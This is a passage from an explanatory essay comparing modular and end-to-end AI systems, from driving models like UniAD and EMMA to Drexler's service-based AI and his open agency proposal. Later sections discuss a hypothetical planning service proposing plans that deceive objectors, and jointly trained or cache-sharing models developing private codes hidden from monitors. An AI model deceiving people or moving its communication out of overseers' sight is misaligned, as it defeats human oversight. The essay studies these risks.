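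As in the physics experiment, joint training favoured the final goal over the steps before it. UniAD tracked objects slightly less well than the best dedicated tracker and drew some map features less accurately than a specialised system.

One of its readable outputs also made a hand-written safety step possible. After the network proposes a path, an ordinary optimisation program moves it away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. In a separate test of the planner, this step reduced the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, although the path strayed slightly further from the human driver's.

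However, the readable outputs don't show all the information the planner uses. Hu and colleagues describe cases in which the tracker missed an object but the planned path was still reasonable, because the planner also receives information that bypasses the tracks. This makes the car more robust, but an engineer can't tell from the tracks alone what information the planner had.

UniAD influenced much of the later research, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point. UniAD's successors have kept the modules but changed how they connect. *ProDrive* (2026) describes one successor, PARA-Drive, which runs perception, prediction and planning in parallel instead of in sequence, making it nearly three times as fast with no loss of accuracy.

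### How far to trust the driving tests

The nuScenes tests are open-loop, so the system proposes a path but the recording continues as the human drove it. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the proposed path, in simulation or on the road, and small errors can build up. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD's developers had validated it only in open-loop tests.

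*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024) describes a very simple network that receives only the car's own motion, with no view of the road. It matched leading systems on both collisions and distance from the human driver's path, because in most of the recordings a car that continues its current motion stays close to that path. Such a network would be unsafe in charge of a car, so good scores on these recordings are weak evidence of driving ability. UniAD's internal comparisons are more useful than its ranking against other systems because they change one design at a time, but they use the same easy recordings.

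The same problem affects Waymo's *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the most thoroughly documented attempt by a driving company to do without required intermediate steps. EMMA is a version of Google's Gemini language model that takes in camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent movements, and writes out the coordinates of the car's future path as text. Training requires only a record of where the car went, so nobody has to label the data. On nuScenes, EMMA's path was on average 0.32 metres from the human driver's, the best result at the time, compared with 0.35 metres for the network that never sees the road.

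Hwang and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Waymo's own driving data, comparing EMMA with Wayformer, a strong specialised model that predicts motion from a list of objects and a map. The distances below are for paths five seconds ahead.

| System | Distance from human path |
|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.628 m |
| EMMA | 0.681 m |
| EMMA with additional training on Waymo's internal data | 0.610 m |
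| The same, with a written rationale before the path | 0.543 m |

The internal dataset holds 24 million examples, about 50 times as many as the public one. Adding it moved the integrated system from behind to ahead, which looks very much like Shah's crossover. But Hwang and colleagues give no result for a Wayformer trained on the same additional data, so some of the improvement may come from the data alone. On the other hand, Wayformer received object positions from powerful offline systems that used laser scanners and could look ahead in the recording, while EMMA had only cameras.

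The final improvement came from restoring intermediate steps. Before outputting a path, EMMA generated a description of the important objects, what they were doing and a general decision such as slowing down. In a separate test on the internal data, this improved planning by 6.7%. Existing perception and prediction models had identified the important objects for the training examples, so EMMA was trained partly with the kinds of modules it might replace.

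Waymo's researchers warn that nothing guarantees the objects named in these written steps will agree with the path EMMA plans, which makes the system's decisions hard to verify. They don't claim that the steps are an interface. EMMA also processed at most four video frames, couldn't use laser or radar data, and needed more computing power than conventional models.

Waymo (2024) presented EMMA as research, not as the software in its robotaxis. Another limitation of EMMA was the resources needed to simulate realistic sensor data for closed-loop tests. The company has since made progress on this, and Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that generates both camera and laser data, including data for rare situations. This simulator would make an integrated driver easier to test, but it is not evidence that Waymo has adopted one.

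Tesla has made the boldest claim. In the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, it said that a single end-to-end network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. If accurate, this is an important commercial example in Shah's favor. But the notes don't compare the new network with the best modular system Tesla could have built from the same data, or show whether the network keeps defined intermediate outputs.

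### What predicts the outcome

The kind of data that is easy to collect matters more than the total amount. Speech translation has plenty of transcripts and translated texts but few recordings paired with translations, so the available data suits a pipeline that transcribes speech and then translates the text. In driving, every trip yields a record of what the driver did, while people have to draw boxes around objects by hand, which favours an integrated system. If data availability were the only factor, driving systems would have dropped intermediate steps well before speech translation systems did.

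Even when intermediate labels are easy to obtain, a modular pipeline won't necessarily remain in use, because an integrated system can learn from them too. The direct Spanish translator of 2017 improved from 47.3 to 48.7 BLEU when it also learned to transcribe. UniAD and EMMA gained in the same way. Where such labels are available, the likely result is a jointly trained system that still produces intermediate outputs, at least while those outputs keep improving its performance.

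The harm a rare error can do probably explains much of the caution in driving. A translation service can tolerate a bad sentence every few minutes, but a car must almost never fail, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument about sample sizes applies to this situation. The evidence on which design handles unusual events better is poor, and a test that averages the distance from a human path can't settle the question. Hwang and colleagues argue that interfaces designed by experts for expected situations may fail in new ones. *AutoMoT* (2026), which proposes a different design, says that conventional end-to-end systems still struggle with rare scenarios. Most of UniAD's failures involved unusual cases such as large trucks and trailers.

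Systems also keep separate parts longer where someone has to verify or replace those parts. Hu and colleagues kept their intermediate tasks partly because they thought planning directly from images did not give enough assurance of safety in busy cities. The translator that corrected the gender gap is another example, with less at stake. A user who needs only a good average result has little reason to want separate parts.

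These factors are consistent with what happened in the five fields, but five cases are too few to separate their effects. Image recognition, speech recognition and text translation all had abundant data for the whole task, could tolerate errors and needed little inspection, so any one of these conditions could have been decisive.

What people remember and publish also biases the record. Shah chose fields where deep learning had already visibly succeeded. A company that spends a year trying to replace its pipeline with one network and fails has little reason to announce it, while a success is good publicity. The direct speech translator that lost by 5.9 points in 2018 is on record because IWSLT publishes the results of both approaches. Contests like this deserve more weight than a list of well-known successes. They also give reason to doubt that every surviving pipeline is a lasting exception,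 since direct speech translation went from that loss to near equality in about seven years.

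## Why might one general agent beat a collection of specialists?

A speech translator does one job, however its developers build it. The generality claim covers the whole range of jobs, so its supporters have to show that one system would do law, chemistry and customer service better or more cheaply than a separate system for each. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019, the version on his own blog), Ngo gave three reasons to expect this: many tasks don't split into separable parts, different tasks draw on the same mental faculties, and if a system learns new tasks quickly, nobody needs to build a new service for each one.

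### Tasks that don't split

Ngo's example was the post he was writing. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations and reading. This impression drew on wide background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He didn't see how CAIS would divide the work of understanding an idea between several services or, if one service did all the understanding, how it would work with another service that wrote essays.

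A writer working from a summary often discovers halfway through a paragraph that the summary lacks something, and the answer to the next query may change what the earlier paragraphs should have said. If the understanding service sent the writing service a summary, as a defender of CAIS could suggest, the two services would therefore end up exchanging nearly all their information.

Ngo objected to building advanced AI from parts whose roles and connections people must specify, or at least understand, because people don't know how the best cognitive structures work. He didn't rule out that advanced AI would have parts, but training might find a better way to divide the system that made no sense to an engineer. He added that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the word would no longer imply anything about safety.

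In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described the kind of system that divides well, which he called nearly decomposable. The parts inside each subsystem affect one another strongly, while the subsystems affect one another only weakly. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long period it responds to the overall state of the others but hardly at all to their details.

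Simon's example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to even out. An engineer needs only the average temperature of each room to predict how one will warm another.

Some tasks can be divided into parts that share little information. A caterer and a florist working on the same wedding need little from each other beyond the table plan, so a narrow interface is enough. Writing Ngo's essay doesn't divide this way, because a small change in his understanding could affect any paragraph.

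Simon also explained why nearly decomposable systems are so common, using a story about two watchmakers. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts, and every interruption makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. The first puts all 1,000 parts together in a single run. The second builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. If each placement has a 1% chance of being interrupted, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million placements per finished watch, and the second needs about 1,200.

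The watchmaking story supports Drexler's expectation that services will come first, since developers can test a component, keep it and build on it. It gives less reason to expect services to stay ahead, because a watch assembled from groups of parts keeps time no better than one assembled in a single run.

### How many links distant skills need

Drexler thinks most complex work is close to Simon's description. Its subtasks interact little, so it is more efficient for developers to assign them to separate services, which they can also reuse elsewhere. He gives the example of a car that chats with its passengers. It needs to be good at both witty conversation and driving, but the two skills overlap little, and he finds it implausible that training them together would be the best way to develop either.

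He also argues that a skill is often best learned outside the task that needs it. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a driving system that learned about people only from driving might not predict that a child would follow a ball into the road. This example also supports the critics, because it is a reason to learn about human behaviour broadly and share the result between tasks, as a single general model does.

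Shah guesses that people divide large tasks only because their brains are limited. If so, that limit would also explain why the links between the parts look sparse. A company may separate its legal and engineering departments more because of how much lawyers and engineers can keep in mind than because its problems divide that way. A system with a larger working memory could use connections that people have never been able to follow.

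Evidence from human work can't easily settle this question, since all of it comes from minds with the same limits. In the discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler, one reader proposed testing it by training two neural networks on unrelated tasks, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, with connections between their internal layers. If those connections stayed weak after training, that would indicate that learning either task helps little with the other.

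Large language models provide some indirect evidence that a very capable general system can work with sparse connections. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which the network contains many blocks and a learned switch activates only a few for each fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. However, its designers chose that sparsity to save computation and may have given up some useful connections.

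However, the blocks don't correspond to jobs a person would recognise. "Mixtral of Experts", a paper on an earlier model of this kind, compared which blocks handled texts on different subjects and found no obvious pattern. These models have the modules Drexler expected, but training determined what the modules do, as Ngo expected.

### Shared faculties and fast learning

Even if tasks can be divided, the shared abilities that Ngo pointed to are a reason to merge services. A legal service and a medical service, for example, both have to read, weigh evidence and notice what a client has left out. Merging them would save even more effort if the combined system learned new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it.

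Drexler had asked how anyone would train such a system. End-to-end training needs an input, an output and a measure of success. A general system would have many of each, and those for conversation, driving and AI research have little in common. He saw no reason to expect a large benefit from learning these tasks together when researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games.

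Work on language models has largely answered this question. The single objective of predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text rewards a network for learning about contracts, chemical reactions and computer programs, because all of them appear in the text. Developers then train the model further on particular kinds of work, with a different measure of success for each. So the many end-to-end relationships that Drexler described still exist, but they start from a shared network that already has most of the faculties.

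A general model can make automation cheaper because many tasks share its training cost. Suppose, for illustration, that building a specialist from scratch costs £10 million per task, while a general model costs £500 million to train and £1 million to adapt to each task. The general model is cheaper for 56 or more tasks. For 1,000 tasks, it costs £1.5 billion instead of £10 billion.

A large model usually costs more to run, though. If each request costs 0.2p more than it would with a specialist, 4.5 billion requests use up the £9 million that a developer saves on one task. A specialist could still be worthwhile for tasks with that many requests. Developers can also make a specialist by training a small model to imitate the general one. If that costs a further £2 million, the small model pays for itself after a billion requests.

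Services could also share a capability without merging completely. Another reader of Shah's summary imagined a language service used by a translator, a spelling corrector and several text classifiers, each of which would send its errors back to improve the language service. Shah broadly agreed that systems could fall anywhere between fully separate services and fully joint training, but warned that the shared representation would become harder for people to interpret as the services adapted to it.

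Language models can also learn quickly, in a way Ngo didn't anticipate. A model can often do an unfamiliar task after reading instructions and a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Ngo thought that a system able to learn so quickly would no longer be a service. But what a model learns from a prompt disappears when the session ends, unless someone saves it, so fast learning is compatible with a bounded job. Shah had worried about the case where someone does save it, because a system with access to an external memory could plan and learn while in use, even if its developers had stopped training it.

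### Whether one agent is simpler

Drexler's broader reply is that a general agent only looks simpler than a collection of services. To do everything the services do, it would need equivalents of all their functions and coordinating mechanisms. In his emails to Shah, Drexler attributed the common belief that agents are more flexible and efficient to an "illusion of simplicity that results from hiding mechanism in a conceptually opaque box".

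He also thought buyers would have little reason to want the box. No single job calls for every ability, and someone who orders a spacecraft design doesn't benefit if the designer can also care for patients. Strong optimisation for a job tends to remove what the job doesn't need, much as engineers build a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to discussions of AI safety, questioned whether integration would be so hard, asking why someone couldn't connect a planning service to a service that carries out plans, and connect both to the internet so that they could call on others. Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't call this an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole assembly towards a single long-term goal, and people could still read a plan before the other service carried it out. This answer protects Drexler's claim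 by limiting it to opaque agents trained as a whole. Such an agent might be difficult to build even if a fairly loose assembly with much the same abilities might be easy.

Language models then weakened the claim about opaque systems too, as Drexler conceded in 2023. A language model's functions are still complicated and hidden, now among billions of learned numbers. But engineers didn't have to design those functions one by one, and the difficulty of doing so had been a large part of his case.

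### What a system gains by acting

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gave two reasons for preferring systems that act. The simpler reason is speed. If human approval takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. The delay therefore becomes a greater disadvantage as the AI improves. The other reason is that people can start to make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

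His other reason is that a system learns more when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose it must find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a material fails, to within a tenth of a degree. It would need about a thousand tests at random temperatures. If it can choose each temperature to halve the remaining range, ten tests are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In problems like this, if ε is the permitted error, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε when they arrive at random, but only with the logarithm of 1/ε when the learner chooses them.

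Gwern applied the same reasoning at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which part of an input to examine and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose its examples, and a system that designs networks can choose which design to try next. His clearest case is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves from game records, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself, where it reached positions that weren't in the records.

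Gwern also offered a short proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything an advisory tool can do, and it will do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. He accepted that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

None of this requires a system to be general. AlphaGo acts and chooses its own experience, but it could still be a service by Drexler's definition because it can only play Go and every game ends. Shah pointed out that services may act in the world and that some would exist to improve the others, so CAIS could have many of the benefits Gwern described. He still thought that removing the boundaries between services would add large gains.

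Gwern's argument therefore counts strongly against a rule that AI may only give advice. But it favours one general agent only if experience from acting in one field improves performance in others, so the dispute again depends on Ngo's point about shared faculties. Also, contrary to what one would expect from Gwern's argument, language models acquired most of their early breadth by predicting text that people had written. Training by trial and error came later and built on that.

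### General models compared with specialists

The online essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* makes the strongest form of the generality claim, that the newest models from a few large developers are the best at virtually every task AI does well and that hardly any specialised models compete with them. Its explanation is that these models learn from the whole internet, developers quickly absorb one another's innovations, and a model can pick up the details of a particular business from further training or its prompt. The essay presents the claim as a good approximation but doesn't measure how well it holds. Dedicated programs for chess and for predicting protein shapes are clear exceptions.

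OpenAI researchers published a more direct comparison in February 2025. They had built a specialised system from the general model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. They designed procedures for generating many candidate programs and choosing which to submit. The system placed in the 49th percentile under the contest's rules and reached gold-medal level only when the researchers relaxed them. A later general model, o3, reached gold-medal level under the ordinary rules without these procedures.

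The specialised procedures had improved on o1, so specialisation helped when the underlying model stayed the same. The next general model, o3, then gained more than the procedures had. This resembles the pattern Sutton described, in which human knowledge of a subject gives a temporary lead. But o3 also had more training, so we can't tell from this comparison what specialised procedures would have added to it.

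Google DeepMind did better at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a general model adapted to mathematics than with two specialised systems. In 2024, people translated the problems into a formal language for AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four of the six, taking up to three days on some. In 2025, a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. But Google had given this version extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions.

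Adaptation can be even more useful for routine work. In 2024 Justin Zhao and colleagues trained copies of ten small open models separately for 31 narrow tasks. The trained models scored on average 10 points higher than GPT-4, a much larger general model that received no such training. Stronger general models have since replaced GPT-4, so the 10-point gap is out of date, but the result still shows that narrow training can make up for a large difference in size when the task is fixed. In driving, too, Waymo's EMMA outperformed the specialised Wayformer only after additional training on driving data.

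Most of the successful specialists in these comparisons started as general models. This favours Ngo's view of where abilities come from, but it is also consistent with Drexler's point that general abilities can support focused, bounded roles.

Model routers, which are programs that decide which model should answer each request, may favour specialists more directly. Isaac Ong and colleagues trained routers in 2024 to choose between a strong, expensive model and a weaker, cheaper one. In some tests this cut costs by more than half without making the answers worse. OpenAI put a router into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, to choose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer, but it also announced that it planned to combine the two in a single model.

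These routers mainly sort requests by difficulty. The two models behind such a router differ mostly in how much computation they use, unlike a lawyer and a chemist, who know different things. The savings show that using a single large model for every question is wasteful, but they are weak evidence that experts in separate fields would outperform a generalist.

### Breaking work into very small steps

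In their exchange about the report, Ngo and Shah agreed that much of their disagreement depends on how far tasks can be decomposed. Shah connected this to the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people or machines can do complex thinking by dividing it into small tasks that each need little context. If the hypothesis is right, even a job that seems to need a goal-directed agent, such as policing, could be split into bounded tasks.

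Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea with people in an experiment published in January 2020. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews, and each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The method caught some false claims because their arguments contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the researchers considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

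Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had far more success with a puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the researchers made several fresh calls to a language model, giving each one the current position and a strategy for choosing the next move. The calls voted on the move, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

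The voting rule makes such long chains possible. Suppose a step has two possible answers, each vote is right 90% of the time, and errors are independent. Voting continues until one answer leads by five. Each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer five ahead can be paired with the sequence in which every vote is reversed. The first sequence has five more right votes than wrong ones, and a right vote is nine times as likely as a wrong one, so the first sequence is 9⁵ times as likely as the second. The odds of a correct decision are therefore 59,049 to 1, and the chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right is about 98%. Without voting, it would be practically zero.

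| Lead required | Average votes per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 25% | almost 0% |
| 5 | 6.2 | 98% | almost 0% |
| 8 | 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A task a thousand times as long needs a lead of eight votes instead of five, so the number of votes per step rises by only about 60%. This is a strong reply to the worry that errors must overwhelm any long chain of services. With more accurate models, an even smaller lead is enough. If each vote is right 99.8% of the time, a lead of three gives a 99% chance of completing a million steps.

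It matters a great deal that the voters' errors are independent, especially when all the voters are copies of one model. Suppose that one step in a thousand, on average, is misleading, and the model gets it wrong 90% of the time. Its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.9%. But voting confirms the wrong answer on the misleading steps, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps drops from 98% to about 36%. Requiring a larger lead in the vote hardly helps, because the chance of meeting no misleading step in 1,000 is only about 37%.

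Voting also requires someone to specify the steps in advance. All the voters must receive the same question, and the system must be able to check whether their answers match. In the Towers of Hanoi, every step is one legal move, and a short description of the position contains all the information required for the next call. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to work out how to divide the problem.

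Ngo's essay meets none of these conditions. Ten writers asked for the next paragraph would produce ten different ones, several of them good, so counting matching answers would not identify a winner. A system could ask them to vote on an outline first, but somebody would have to know which outlines were worth considering, and the best one might become clear only after half the essay was written. Research and management often have the same difficulty, because working out the next step is a large part of the job. An orchestrator for such work would need much of the broad understanding that Ngo attributed to a unified agent.

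## Can coordination give separate services the benefits of integration?

Drexler replies to his critics that a unified agent would need coordinating mechanisms of its own. He told Shah that these mechanisms should presumably work just as well between relatively transparent services. If so, services could have any kind of integration that an agent could have.

He named several such mechanisms. One service can coordinate others. A system can use a kind of map to match each task to a suitable service. Services can exchange vectors (lists of numbers like those inside a neural network) instead of text. Developers can also jointly fine-tune, or further train, services that often work together.

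This is a good argument that services can be integrated, but it doesn't show that integrating them takes no more resources than building one system, or that they remain separate afterwards. Removing a wall in Simon's building lets two rooms share heat perfectly but also makes them one room, and integrating services could merge them in the same way.

### Coordinators and a map of tasks

Drexler models coordination on human organisations, which can do things that none of their members could do alone. He argues that managing a project overlaps only a little with the specialist work inside it. The manager of a new chemical plant has to know when the reactor design will be ready and what it will cost, but can usually leave the choice of catalyst to the chemists. A coordinating service could therefore work with much less information than the services under it use in total. This separation fails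 when a specialist detail affects the rest of the project, for example if one catalyst would require a different site and a new safety permit.

Drexler proposed a "task space" for finding the right service for a task. A neural network gives every task and every service a vector, and training places services near the tasks they do well. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the space had only three dimensions (language, medicine and law), a request to translate a cardiologist's letter might have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0).

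| Service | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Medical translator | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.99 |
| General translator | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Medical question answering | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Legal translator | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 0.57 |

Real vectors would have many more dimensions, and could also encode limits on cost or speed. Searching them takes little compute. When Drexler wrote, a program running on a single processor could search more than ten million vectors and find the 100 nearest matches in milliseconds, and Alibaba was using it to recommend products.

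Drexler pictured services as tiles covering the space of tasks. If a task fell in a gap, a slower service would train a new system to fill it, and if that service couldn't do so, an even broader one would do the necessary AI research. The first customer with an unusual task would wait longer and pay more than later ones.

Matching tasks to services works once somebody has described a task that a service can do. A request to make a hospital's discharge process safer has no obvious match, except a broad service that works out what the smaller tasks are. Mapping the task space therefore doesn't remove the need for a capable orchestrator. In 2023 Drexler described the task space as a relatively flat form of organisation, and thought that more stable patterns of delegation were closer to how AI was developing.

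### A plan maker joined to a plan executor

An orchestrator's work is also the hardest to keep bounded. In his exchange with Wei Dai about connecting services into a general agent, Shah imagined a plan maker that thinks for an hour and a plan executor that carries out the next step of a partly finished plan. Each would have a bounded job, and together they would be generally intelligent. Shah at first believed the pair would not tend to seek resources or resist interference, because he couldn't see where any long-term optimisation would come from.

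Dai asked him to suppose that someone requested a plan to cure cancer. A one-hour limit wouldn't prevent the plan maker from proposing something that caused human extinction or involved deceiving anyone who might object. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai was imagining developers in a hurry, who would switch from optimising plans for human readers to optimising them for direct use by machines.

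Shah conceded the point. The dangerous subgoals would still exist, but they would be "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that produced it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why.

Limiting how long a service computes therefore does not limit how far ahead it can plan. An hour of computation can produce a ten-year plan. If the executor takes one step a day, it will finish the plan in about 3,650 calls, each lasting no more than a day. The long-term goal is stated in the request and recorded in the plan, so neither service needs a goal of its own. If a third service regularly compares results with the original request and orders a new plan when progress is poor, the three services together will pursue the goal much as an agent does.

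People could still read or delete the plan, but they would lose much of this advantage if developers trained the plan maker and the executor together on final results. The plan's wording could then become a private code, just as a transcriber and a translator trained together might learn to use odd punctuation to mark sarcasm.

Shah expected such agents to arrive late because the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and because he thought very long-term planning was more fundamentally difficult than other skills. Dai answered that Drexler's own report included long-term strategic planners among the services. They agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to settle it.

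### Sending internal states instead of text

The evidence on vector exchange has changed most since 2019, because researchers have now built language models that communicate by exchanging vectors. Most of these systems use the key-value cache. As a model reads, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token (a word or part of a word). The model stores these lists in the cache and reuses them as it writes. One model can pass its cache to another instead of a written message.

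*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams in which only the final member writes text. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. In the other, specialists in mathematics, science and programming work separately, and a summariser combines their results. Each team's members are copies of one model with different instructions.

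A language model normally converts the output of its last layer into a token, which it uses as input for producing the next one. Here the model skips the token and feeds the output back in as numbers, after a fixed correction that makes them resemble its usual input. It repeats this step up to 80 times, then passes its cache to the next member, which adds it to its own cache.

A model's internal state can in principle carry far more information than a token of text. Zou and colleagues assume that an internal state records thousands of independent features, each positive, negative or absent. The smallest Qwen model they tested has 2,560 dimensions, so its state could take 3²⁵⁶⁰ values. A token can take only about 152,000 values, the size of the vocabulary. Expressing one state without loss would therefore take at least 2,560 × log 3 / log 152,000 tokens, or about 236.

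The measured gains in accuracy are much smaller. Zou and colleagues report that, compared with teams that communicate in text, accuracy improved by an average of 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for the specialists. A simple average of the differences in their tables for the Qwen models gives even smaller gains, about 1.5 percentage points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists. The text-based teams did slightly better on several tests. Either text had been losing little that these tasks required, or the models, which had not been trained to communicate this way, couldn't use most of the extra information.

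The savings in time and tokens are much clearer. The teams ran about four times as fast as those that communicated in text and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens. A developer could reasonably adopt the method for its speed even if the answers were no better.

A cache also gives the recipient more information than a message would, because it includes the sender's instructions and everything the sender has read, along with its conclusions. If a planner reads a confidential file and sends the critic its cache instead of a two-line summary, the critic receives a representation of the whole file. Drexler wanted to limit what each service could do by controlling what information reached it, and sharing caches removes much of that control.

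Zou and colleagues provide a "debug mode" that converts the internal steps into readable text. They estimate that a complete conversion could require hundreds of tokens per step, so a short version may leave out a great deal.

### Connecting different models

Unlike copies of one model, different models don't share an internal format. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network called a fuser to connect two different models without changing either model. The sender and the receiver both process the question, then the fuser combines their caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A learned gate at each layer can block this addition.

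Fu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a coding model that sends a writing model an instruction about where to insert some content. The instruction is ambiguous when given in words, and the writing model puts the content in the wrong place. The cache can convey the position directly.

With three senders, cache exchange was on average 3.1 to 5.4 points more accurate than text exchange and about two and a half times as fast overall. For one pair of models, writing the message took 1.3 seconds, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. Most of the tests used very small models, and the receiver in the main comparison had 0.6 billion parameters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to leading models.

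The comparison also favours the cache, because Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 examples but didn't train the models that exchanged text to work together. Their other experiments give some idea of how much this difference in training matters. The table shows average scores across four tests of knowledge and reasoning, all with the same receiver.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
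| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Text from a different model | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of the receiver, through a fuser | 46.4% |
| Cache from a different model, through a fuser | 48.0% |

Connecting the receiver to a copy of itself through a fuser produced a higher score than giving it text from a different model, even though the copy contains no knowledge that the receiver lacks. Replacing the copy with a different model added only 1.6 points. Most of the advantage over text therefore seems to come from the trained connection rather than from knowledge in the other model that words couldn't express. A fairer test would also train the two models to communicate through text.

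Trained connections make services harder to replace. Any language model can read another's English, but a fuser works in one direction between two particular models. Connecting each of ten models to all the others would take 90 fusers, and replacing one model would mean retraining 18 of them. Fu and colleagues list the resources needed to connect many models as an unsolved problem. They also found that a much weaker sender can mislead a stronger receiver, though written messages carry the same risk.

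Some newer methods reduce this burden. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a way to blend two models' caches by simple interpolation, without training a connection. The blend can outperform both models. However, the caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments covered only models from one family that split text into tokens identically. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes research on a format that quite different models could share. If each model needed one translator into the format and one out of it, ten models would need 20 translators instead of 90.

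A common format would restore one benefit of modular design, since a developer could replace a model without rebuilding every connection. People still couldn't read what passed between the models. Fu and colleagues count this as a possible privacy gain, because models could cooperate without exchanging explicit text. But the unreadable format would also hide the content from anyone monitoring the models.

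### Training services through one another

Unlike a fuser, which leaves both models unchanged, joint fine-tuning changes the services themselves. The reader of Shah's summary who imagined a shared language service suggested treating a whole network of services as a stochastic computation graph. This is a diagram of calculations, some of which may involve chance, through which a training signal can pass backwards. Developers could then train any part of the network end to end without changing the rest. The reader conjectured that if they trained all of it, the network would be equivalent to some agent that maximises a single measure of success. He doubted that real services would fit the diagram neatly, partly because some of them create new services.

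The arrangements below range from fully separate services to a single network.

| Arrangement | What training changes | What people can read | Replacing one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate services that exchange text | Each service by itself | The messages | Usually simple |
| Fixed services with a trained connection | The connection | Each service's final output | Requires a new connection |
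| Services fine-tuned together | The services and their shared habits | Messages, which may have acquired hidden meanings | May require retraining the others |
| One network | Everything at once | The final output, plus any steps its designers require | Not possible in the ordinary sense |

A system can integrate some services and keep others separate. Drexler suggested joint fine-tuning for services that repeatedly perform the same task together. If distant skills need as few links as he expected, developers could merge speech recognition with translation and leave both separate from payments. This could plausibly keep most of the boundaries between services. But joint training is most worthwhile where services exchange the most information, so those boundaries will tend to disappear first.

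Shah replied to Drexler's whole list that the more tightly people integrate services, the more opaque the system will become, which also makes malicious behaviour harder to notice. Drexler partly concedes this when he describes the vectors as "opaque". Drexler's mechanisms can give services many of the benefits of integration, but the strongest mechanisms do so by removing the features that made him prefer services.

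The loss need not be total, since UniAD's jointly trained modules still produced some outputs that people could read.

### Ngo's dilemma and the open agency

Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* raises a similar difficulty: powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system.

To run a drug-development programme, developers could use a single model that understands chemistry, medical trials, regulation and finance. It would coordinate the work well, but it would know enough to cause serious harm if it had the wrong goal. They could instead use hundreds of narrow tools, none of which could do much damage. The service would then need to detect when a toxicology result changes the budget and the order of the trials, and a system able to do that reliably would need most of the understanding that the developers had tried to avoid putting in one place.

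In February 2023 Drexler proposed the open agency, an arrangement in which services can be powerful and safety is meant to come from how people organise them. Some models generate many different plans, other models criticise and compare them, and most are discarded. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions. People give directions throughout, so they don't have to get a single system's goals right at the first attempt.

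He stressed that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A very capable general model could fill any or all of these roles. This departs from the specialised systems he imagined in 2019 and avoids the weak side of Ngo's dilemma. If a powerful model proposes a harmful plan, a critic can reject it before it is carried out. Each model would still have to be reasonably reliable, but the design could tolerate some failures.

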